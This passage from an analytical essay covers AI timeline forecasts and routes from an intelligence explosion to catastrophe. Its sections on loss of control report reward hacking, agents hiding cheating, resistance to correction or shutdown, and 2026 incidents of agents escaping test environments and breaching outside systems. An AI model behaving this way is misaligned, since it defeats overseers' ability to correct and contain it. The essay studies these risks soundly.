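Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023. In the abstract of his essay, he predicted only "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and it is hard to say whether the chips and methods of 2023 were enough. In the essay itself, he expected people to have created such intelligence within thirty years, and they hadn't. The range he gave, 2005 to 2030, is still open. In *Technological Singularity*, another version of the essay, he based the forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware.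 Hardware did keep improving, but it didn't lead to superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to check because he made many predictions about intermediate steps. Their results are mixed. He expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. He also expected that by 2009 people would produce most text by dictating to computers, but nearly everyone still typed. The dictation prediction comes from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses that book as one of five case studies to develop ways of judging AI forecasts. Kurzweil's date for a machine that can pass as human in conversation is 2029, which has not yet arrived.

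### A curve that became infinite in November 2026

One famous forecast of a singularity was about population and had nothing to do with AI. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. The actual population that day was a little over eight billion.

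Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and would grow faster. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* gives the underlying equation as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with k close to 1. If k is exactly 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population, and each doubling takes half the time left before the end date. The model of self-improving AI has the same mathematics when λ − β is 1.

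The curve fit two thousand years of population estimates well, typically differing from them by about 7%. Von Foerster's group also calculated how well people in the past could have predicted the date from the population figures available to them. Elizabeth I would have been within 110 years and Napoleon within 30, so the forecast seemed to become more accurate as the date approached.

The forecast failed because people had fewer children as they grew richer, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth. Alexander (2019) traces the failure to the slowdown in population growth that began in the 1960s. The formula required growth of about 1.5% a year in 1960, 3% in 1994 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994.

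For decades, anyone who compared only the total population with the curve would have missed that the growth rate had fallen below what the formula required. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the end date. The fast growth of the 1960s had put it ahead, and it stayed ahead even after growth had dropped to half the required rate. The same could happen with AI, so a time horizon that is ahead of schedule is weaker evidence of an approaching explosion than doubling times that keep getting shorter.

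Alexander thinks AI could restart the process that stalled, because money could buy more AI researchers without anyone having to raise and educate them. That is a fair reason not to treat the failure of von Foerster's population forecast as refuting the software loop. But his curve had fitted two thousand years of data, while the AI trends cover less than a decade, and the fit did not show which part of the mechanism would fail.

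### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Individual failed forecasts are easy to pick out, so a large collection gives a fairer test. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance if there was one, and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

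The 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied gave widely different dates, and gaps of fifty years were common. But 34 of them (36%) gave a date between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. A date in that range is close enough to seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster will probably have retired before it can be proved wrong. The twenty-year claim is in the middle of this range, which is a reason to be suspicious of it, though Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster only weak evidence of a bias.

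Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts and non-experts gave almost the same distribution of dates, was a mistake. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecaster relied on expert intuition without further argument. Kurzweil, Good and at least three others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

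Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. The share that placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for researchers working on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small, but people who had chosen to work on human-level AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, as Müller and Bostrom also found in their survey.

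Another of Armstrong and Sotala's comparisons is only weak evidence that newer forecasts might repeat the old errors. They found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had been made about as far ahead as the rest. Fifteen is a small sample, though, and only forecasts with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, which excludes nearly all long-range forecasts, however wrong they may turn out to be.

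AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that predictions made before and after 2000 looked ahead by similar amounts. Six made before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All six gave waits below the overall median of 30 years, which had a (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, probability of happening by chance. But a larger early survey was not especially optimistic, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. The field's reputation for early overconfidence may therefore owe much to the few people who chose to make public predictions. In the cleaned data, public statements gave dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people.

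The expected wait for AI in AI Impacts' combined survey forecasts fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 18 in December 2024. This decline also fits badly with the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, which implies a constant wait. The latest forecast is close enough to twenty years to invite suspicion, but the earlier ones were much longer.

### Whether people predict it for their own lifetimes

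The "Maes-Garreau law" is the suggestion that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Armstrong's first write-up of the data, *AI timeline predictions*, includes a simpler count by Sotala, who assumed that everyone lived to 80. In that count, 31 of 65 predictions put AI within the forecaster's lifetime, as did 19 of 46 when he kept only each person's earliest prediction.

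AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and the number of years they expected to wait for AI. If wanting AI to arrive before they died had influenced their forecasts, older forecasters should have given much shorter waits.

The suspicion that forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes may be fairer for a singularity than for human-level AI, which wouldn't by itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, collected public predictions of when people could copy their minds into computers. The dates reportedly matched the years the forecasters would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data. The merger of people with machines that Kurzweil predicts is closer to copying minds than to human-level AI, the subject of Armstrong and Sotala's collection.

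### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts about AI test scores have mostly been wrong in the opposite direction from Simon's. The 2022 persuasion tournament had 172 questions, and the answers to 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

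| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts did better than superforecasters on all four AI questions. The same improvement in language models raised every score, so the four results aren't independent, and the evidence for the experts is much weaker than the roughly 65 to 1 found by multiplying the probabilities. It still counts against the superforecasters' judgement of AI in particular. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

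The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Group medians were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that they beat the rule either. Trend lines like METR's are therefore somewhat credible over two or three years, though von Foerster's curve is a reason to be wary of extending them for sixty.

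The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel also underestimated AI progress. In a survey held from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score forecast for 2030, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

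The jump was less dramatic in absolute terms. A reader points out in the comments that the test had 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Together, the earlier models had already solved three different problems. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a little luck could have changed the result considerably.

Test designers have also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. After about four months, METR's enlarged set of tasks could no longer reliably measure the best model.

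None of this offsets Simon's error, because his forecast was about work and the tournament's questions were mainly about tests. AI can improve on tests much faster than expected, and it can still be a long time before it does a whole job without supervision. The recent record is a reason to expect high test scores sooner, but to be more careful about predicting how soon AI will take over research.

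### The grading of *AI 2027*

A detailed scenario is easier to check than a single predicted date because it makes more predictions that can be tested. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project compared the first year of its own scenario, *AI 2027*, with what happened. It estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

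The 65% figure is an average across categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. The Project considers the higher figure less useful because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace, and it thinks the main uncertainty is what that computing power will achieve.

The measures behind the average varied widely. *AI 2027* forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. METR's time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace on the scenario's original graph, but that graph contained an error. The horizon was growing at 104% of the pace on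 a corrected curve.

Progress was also behind the scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up research, largely because the scenario started from too high an estimate. That estimate was made before METR's trial showed that AI slowed experienced developers down. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said the high starting point arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, since AI's usefulness to researchers had risen significantly during the year.

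At 65% of the predicted pace, the progress from automated coding to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff, the Project moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. An error of this size could disrupt plans for 2027, but it hardly affects a claim about 2046. The bigger limitation is that the grade covers only 2025, when people still did most of the research. The acceleration later in the scenario might happen at 65% of the predicted pace, much faster, or not at all.

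The forecasters didn't treat the grade as decisive. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast AGI by 2027. A scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, and two as too early to grade. It rates one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

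Cotra's biological anchors forecast was too slow, mainly because it underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. In a retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that she was close on spending and on the price of computing power. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold improvement and a 243-fold one. She based her estimate mainly on a study of how the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell over time. Researchers had already found most of the easy gains on that task. She had identified the rate of algorithmic improvement as the input she was least sure of.

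### What seventy years without success imply

The simplest way to turn a record of failure into a probability is a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Treat each year since the Dartmouth conference as one attempt to build human-level AI, with the same unknown chance p of success. Before the first attempt, assume that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the more pessimistic values become more likely, in proportion to (1 − p)^n. Averaging over them gives the chance of at least one success in the next m years:

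P = m / (n + m + 1)

With 70 failures since 1956 and 20 years to go, this is 20/91, or 22%.

The starting assumption is hard to defend. It implies a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 95% chance (20/21) within the first twenty. Even Simon, writing in 1965, allowed until 1985. Seventy years of failure have reduced the effect of that assumption, but it still inflates the 22% figure somewhat.

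In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson replaced the first-year chance of one half with a much smaller number, based on comparisons such as how often ambitious research projects succeed. If f is the first-year chance, the formula becomes

P = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. With f at 1/300, close to Davidson's preferred value, the chance for the next twenty years is 20/389, or about 5%. It is 11% if f is 1/100 and 2% if f is 1/1,000. The result now depends more on the choice of f than on the seventy years of failure.

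Davidson also measured attempts in research effort or computing power instead of calendar years. This usually gives a higher probability, because both have been growing. If research effort grows by 10% a year, the next twenty years will contain almost six times as much research as the whole period since 1956. After weighing the different versions, he put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

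These numbers deliberately leave out nearly everything people know about present-day AI. Laplace's rule would give the same 22% if the best program in the world could only play draughts. Including that knowledge requires estimating how much more likely the current evidence is if human-level AI will arrive within twenty years than if it won't. If it were five times as likely, a figure chosen only for illustration, Laplace's odds of 20 to 71 would become 100 to 71, a probability of 58%. The odds from f = 1/300, which are 20 to 369, would become 100 to 369, or 21%.

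Most disagreement about dates is over that factor of five. Someone impressed by AI writing most of the code at leading companies might choose 20. A sceptic might choose 2, because the programs of the 1960s also impressed the people who knew them best. Either way, the resulting probability is for human-level AI, and an intelligence explosion would need the further steps described earlier.

### What a record can test

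Armstrong and Sotala argued that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and that people forecasting human-level AI almost never get such feedback. People who forecast AI test scores now get it within a year or two. With enough questions, they can check their calibration, such as whether events they gave a 20% chance happened about a fifth of the time.

So far, good calibration on short-range questions hasn't helped identify whose long-range estimates to trust. In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

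More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will test judgement about human-level AI better than any mathematics benchmark, but it won't show who is good at forecasting an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion has never happened, and forecasts of one could be checked against only a single outcome. If a forecaster gives it a 20% chance by 2046 and it doesn't happen, the true chance could have been 20%, 2% or 60%.

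## From a date to a probability of catastrophe

Knowing the date of an intelligence explosion would not tell us whether it would be a disaster. Most risk tables skip this last step, from explosion to catastrophe. Chan and colleagues describe three ways an explosion could lead to catastrophe. People could lose control of superintelligent systems, dangerous capabilities could spread faster than society can defend itself, or one side's lead in AI could become so large that it provokes a war or gives that side unchecked power. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, lists similar routes and connects loss of control most directly with extinction.

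### Loss of human control

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method used for ChatGPT and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, makes the case for this route in a series of lectures. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and run the world much as people do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

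His argument starts from how companies train AI agents. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so an agent may learn to seek the score instead of the result its developers wanted. When developers penalise cheating, agents sometimes learn to cheat less visibly. A far more capable agent might work out that people could prevent it from getting a high score by correcting it or switching it off, and it might be able to stop them.

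An AI takeover would not require malice. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) draw on two ideas from the philosophy of AI. One is that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a clever system won't necessarily have good aims. The other is that almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down. They also give an economic reason why a takeover could happen without a rebellion. A company that keeps slow human managers in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't, so people could hand over control gradually and find that they can't take it back.

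An intelligence explosion would make these risks harder to manage. Christiano (2026) writes in his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* that the six months after full automation of AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer. Safety researchers would then have months to solve problems they haven't solved in a decade, and would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

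The most common objection, made by optimists quoted in the L.A. Times, is that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and operate things in the physical world, which would give governments a chance to intervene. Employers also usually adopt new technology slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs after they became invaluable for them. In the same blog, Scott Alexander gives only a 25% chance that employers would take less than three years to use human-level AI for even half of the knowledge work it could do.

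Christiano expects AI systems to find ways round this. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks they could hack, manipulate people, invent weapons and take over existing robots. Slow deployment seems to be a strong objection to predictions of a takeover within months of an intelligence explosion, but a much weaker one over twenty years, because by then people may have put AI in charge of the factories.

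Safeguards might also work. Developers use weaker models to supervise stronger ones and monitor the reasoning that models write out before they act. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano says nobody has yet shown that these methods work for advanced systems. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, making its goals compatible with people's. The lack of a plan is alarming if superintelligence arrives in 2028, but much less informative about 2045, since researchers would have had another 17 years to find one.

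Growiec and Prettner reply that extra time may not help enough, because nobody can correct the mistake once a misaligned system has taken control. But engineers can learn by trial and error on weaker systems first, as they are doing now. The disagreement is about whether those lessons will still apply to a system that understands its tests better than the testers do. Nobody can settle this with today's models, and it probably explains much of the gap between low and high estimates of the risk.

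### Misuse that outruns defences

AI could also cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what someone asks. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, observe that AI removes bottlenecks, so one determined person might do harm that used to require a team of specialists. Chan and colleagues name AI-enabled pandemics and attacks on critical infrastructure as examples. Groups that want to kill very large numbers of people are rare, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention one, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out nerve-agent attacks and tried to make a biological weapon.

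The speed of an intelligence explosion matters because attack and defence don't necessarily speed up together. If AI finds a flaw in a program, AI can also write the repair, and a company can install it the same day. But a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. Compressing ten years of biological research into one would make designing a vaccine much faster, but it would speed up giving it to eight billion people much less.

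Physical work also slows attackers, because turning a design into a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill that software can't supply. Developers can refuse dangerous requests, restrict their most capable models to people they have checked, and give defenders access first. These measures work best while only a few companies have such models. They would be much less useful if someone stole a model or its developer published it for anyone to run.

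Even a successful attack would be unlikely to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one assessment that extinction from an engineered pathogen is extremely unlikely but not impossible, although Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics this century as high as 1 in 30. Misuse therefore adds more to the probability of a global catastrophe than to that of extinction. Grey and Segerie set the threshold for a catastrophe at roughly a tenth of the world's population, with recovery still possible.

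AI could reduce some of the same risks, for instance by detecting outbreaks sooner or making vaccines easier to design. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic pandemic over twenty years would be 3% without advanced AI, that these uses of AI cut it by a third, and that AI adds a separate 2% risk. A table that lists each hazard on its own row would show 2% for AI, but the overall risk would rise by only about one percentage point. Such a table has no obvious place to record the reduction in pandemic risk due to AI.

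### A decisive lead

An explosion could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two countries are six months apart and the leader's research becomes ten times faster once it is automated. By the time the second country reaches the same point, the leader will have made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. A government that saw this coming might attack before the gap opened, and Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke a conflict. If no war came, the leading country's government might be able to ignore its foreign rivals, its courts and its legislature.

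Perfectly obedient AI would make it easier for a small group to hold power, because the group would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. Preventing a loss of control to machines would therefore leave this danger in place and might increase it.

A lead in software might not be decisive, because a country with better AI would still have to build whatever the AI designed, and its rivals might still have nuclear weapons in the meantime. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi (2026) reports that Christiano doubts the leading companies could keep a very powerful model from being stolen. Theft would narrow the lead, but it would also give dangerous capabilities to more people.

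The severity of this route varies greatly. One study cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins estimates that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, while another research team predicts less soot in the atmosphere and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might kill far fewer people and still be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

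Chan and colleagues propose measures against all three dangers, such as placing auditors inside companies, limiting how fast capabilities grow, keeping automated research on isolated networks, and developing ways to verify international agreements before anyone needs them. Governments have adopted few of these measures, so it is hard to say how much they would reduce the risk.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

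During 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits their developers had set. The best-known case is the Hugging Face breach, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computers in three incidents, and that the UK AI Security Institute recorded unauthorised actions on the live internet by Claude Mythos 5 during another test.

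These events show that such behaviour happens in practice. Nobody explicitly told the agents to break into those systems, and in the Hugging Face case they cooperated on a large scale. Christiano thinks that the breach followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not aim to take over and did not come to see people as obstacles. Those are very large exceptions, because an agent that breaks rules to do well on a test is quite different from one that aims to run the world. Nobody knows how readily further training would turn the first kind into the second.

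The harm was also small. Christiano says in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* that the Hugging Face breach and similar events caused "very small-scale harms". He bases his fear of irreversible harm on what much more powerful systems might do. In Anthropic's three cases, the company had turned off the models' normal cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and faulty test environments contributed. Hubinger, who is very worried about future systems, calls the risk from existing ones "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*.

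For some hazards, analysts can use small events to estimate the frequency of large ones. They assume that death tolls follow a particular mathematical distribution, fit it to the many small events and extend it to the rare huge ones. This would not work for AI yet, because the record of incidents is very short, companies discover and disclose them unevenly, and a breach by today's agents may have different causes from a takeover by a superintelligence.

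The incidents can still change a probability estimate. Suppose someone put the chance of catastrophe at 5% if an explosion occurred, and thought such incidents were twice as likely in a world where control would eventually fail as in one where it wouldn't. The odds would rise from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of about 9.5%. If the incidents were only slightly more likely in the first world, the estimate would barely change. The incidents may also lower the risk itself by giving companies a reason to improve their security, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some of their training.

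### The probabilities people give

Forecasters give probabilities of catastrophe ranging from almost zero to near certainty, but the events they describe differ so much that a single ranking of the forecasters would be misleading.

Yann LeCun has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid, and published lists of such estimates usually record this as below 0.01%. Taken literally, the comparison implies an even smaller number. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a chance of 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid more than a kilometre across will hit the Earth in the coming century, and an asteroid that size probably wouldn't kill everyone. Gary Marcus gives no number, but Antena 3 reports that he expects AI to worsen serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out.

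At the other extreme, published lists usually put Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate above 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's at about 99% or more. Growiec and Prettner, whose own argument needs only a low risk, cite both men's work as suggesting that the risk may be much higher.

Christiano has given several figures, which fall between these extremes. The earliest in the table below come from a 2023 interview reported in Futurism's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*.

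| Person and date | Event | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | Usually listed as below 0.01% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover with many or most people dead | None stated | 10% to 20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | Up to about 50% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
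| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within one year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | The same | Within three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | If developers build AI as fast and easily as they can | About 50% |
| Yudkowsky | Extinction or a comparable AI catastrophe | Usually listed without one | Usually listed as above 95% |
| Yampolskiy | Extinction or a comparable AI catastrophe | Usually listed without one | Usually listed as about 99% or more |

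Christiano's 15% looks higher than Hubinger's figure and covers a much shorter period, but the two estimates could both be right because Christiano's is for a broader event. Hubinger's figure is for everyone's death. Christiano's is for a takeover, which he thinks is reasonably likely to kill many people but which most people might survive.

Christiano's views have changed since 2023, mostly on timing. In 2023 he gave roughly even odds of disaster if human-level AI arrived, and he now gives roughly even odds if companies hurry. But he used to describe a general danger with no date, and now he expects much of it within a few years. His estimates of "10% to 20%" in 2023 and "15%" in 2026 don't show this change on their own.

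Zvi also reports that Christiano gave a one in three chance on the podcast that, if nothing slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. This is the probability of a capability, not a catastrophe, so it belongs with the forecasts of dates. Multiplying it by his coin flip (50%) gives about 17%, four times the 4% he gave in September for loss of control within a year. The September figure allows for people slowing down, and he may also have become more worried during the autumn.

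He doesn't claim that these numbers come from a model. In the lectures he says that nobody has a comparable set of past events to consult, and that any figure is someone's opinion.

### Working out the row

A table entry for the twenty-year claim needs two inputs, the chance of a singularity by the end of 2046 and the chance of a catastrophe if there is one. Someone who relied mainly on surveys might put the chance of a singularity at about 20%, and someone who trusted recent trends might put it at 80%. For the chance of a catastrophe given a singularity, 1% to 20% covers much, but not all, serious opinion. Each cell below gives the product of the two chances, followed by the equivalent constant annual chance.

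| Chance of a singularity by 2046 | 1% chance of catastrophe if it occurs | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% (1 in 10,000 a year) | 1% (1 in 2,000) | 4% (1 in 490) |
| 50% | 0.5% (1 in 4,000) | 2.5% (1 in 790) | 10% (1 in 190) |
| 80% | 0.8% (1 in 2,500) | 4% (1 in 490) | 16% (1 in 115) |

The results differ by a factor of 80. A factor of four comes from the chance of a singularity and a factor of 20 from the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Even if everyone agreed about the date, most of the disagreement would remain. Forecasters have still put far more work into dates, probably because they can estimate dates by extending trends.

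Reasonable estimates can also fall outside this range. An 80% chance of a singularity, combined with Christiano's 50% chance of catastrophe, gives a 40% chance of catastrophe over twenty years, or one in 40 a year. A 5% chance of a singularity, combined with a 0.1% chance that it would lead to catastrophe, gives one in 400,000 a year.

The two inputs also depend on each other. An explosion in 2029 would leave less time to prepare than one in 2044, so it would probably be more dangerous. If there were a 25% chance of an explosion by 2030, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a further 25% chance of an explosion between then and 2046, with a 5% risk, the total probability of catastrophe would be 5% + 1.25%, or 6.25%. Using the 5% risk for both periods would give only 2.5%.

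RAND's annual rate for a supereruption, 6.7 in 100,000, comes to about 0.13% over twenty years. Even the lowest figure in the table is slightly higher. The comparison has three problems, though, so it doesn't establish that AI is more dangerous than supervolcanoes under every one of these assumptions.

First, the 0.13% is the chance of an eruption, not of a global collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction. If one supereruption in ten led to a catastrophe as bad as the one in the AI row, the volcanic figure would fall to 0.013%, a fifteenth of the lowest AI figure. This would make AI look worse by comparison, but the one-in-ten share is a guess.

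The second problem is that AI risk changes from year to year, as Christiano's two September figures imply. If the risk is 4% in the first year and 15% over three, it must average about 5.9% a year in the other two. On his view, the risk by 2029 is already almost the 16% that the table spreads over twenty years. The risk from a singularity might also largely disappear once people had come through it with safe systems and stable governments, whereas the chance of a supereruption, at a constant rate, keeps growing and reaches about 6.5% over a thousand years.

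The remaining problem is that AI risk, unlike the frequency of volcanic eruptions, depends on what people decide. Suppose there were a one in three chance that companies rushed, with a 50% chance of catastrophe if they did and 5% if they didn't. The overall figure would be 20%, which would not describe either situation well. People can also change the outcome if enough of them act on a warning, so a high estimate could be reasonable when someone makes it and look wrong twenty years later.

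### Whether to use such numbers at all

Some critics think these probabilities do more harm than good. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert measurement. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Christiano describes his own figures as subjective beliefs, which answers part of the complaint, but people who repeat the figures often leave that out.

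The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the objection more fully in their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. They argue that before a government imposes costly rules, it needs a justification that even people who disagree can accept. An insurer can justify a probability by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate one from the laws of physics. Human extinction caused by AI has no relevant past cases and no comparable theory, so forecasters can rely only on personal judgement.

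They also doubt that a forecaster's good record on other questions helps much, because forecasting contests barely penalize errors about very rare events. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen loses 0.0001 points, and someone who gives 0.01% loses practically nothing. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks a hundredfold and still win.

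This is a strong argument against treating any of the figures as a measurement. It is weaker as an argument for leaving the figures out, because a decision implies a view of the probability whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a safety measure costs C and would reduce the probability of a catastrophe by a fraction f, and the catastrophe would cause a loss L. The measure is worth its cost if

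p > C / (f × L)

If a measure costs 0.1% of one year's world output and would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would cost ten years' output, the measure is worth its cost when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that accepts those figures and rejects the measure is acting as though the probability were below 0.1%. RAND declined to give a probability for AI, but officials who read its report still have to decide how much to spend.

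The implicit number is only a threshold, though. Officials need to know whether the risk is above 0.1%, and they can often decide that without choosing between 2% and 10%. They may also doubt that the measure would work. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that are useful over a wide range of risk estimates, such as those that make society more resilient. That is sensible when such policies are available, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt expensive measures, such as a long pause, that are worthwhile only if the risk is fairly high.

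Growiec and Prettner find that even a low probability of extinction would justify large spending on safety. Under their assumptions, society might prefer not to build transformative AI at all if it couldn't remove the risk. The result depends partly on how much better life could become, because if wellbeing could rise without limit, a large enough benefit could justify risking everyone's life. Their conclusion therefore depends less on the probability of extinction than most do, but it relies on a contestable judgement about value.

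A number is also more useful if readers can see the method behind it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They judged each method by its rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for a small research group, and usefulness for policy, and found that none was best on every criterion. They recommend wider use of structured expert elicitation, including the Delphi technique, and criticise researchers for continuing to cite weak estimates when better ones exist.

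Beard and colleagues discuss multiplying conditional probabilities, the method used in the table above. It makes the assumptions visible, but people can still put very different numbers into it. They describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, which used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. The factor of 80 between the AI estimates is small by comparison, but that may only be because the chosen ranges were too narrow.

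Another difficulty is that the argument behind an estimate might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg examined this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety of particle colliders as their main example. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

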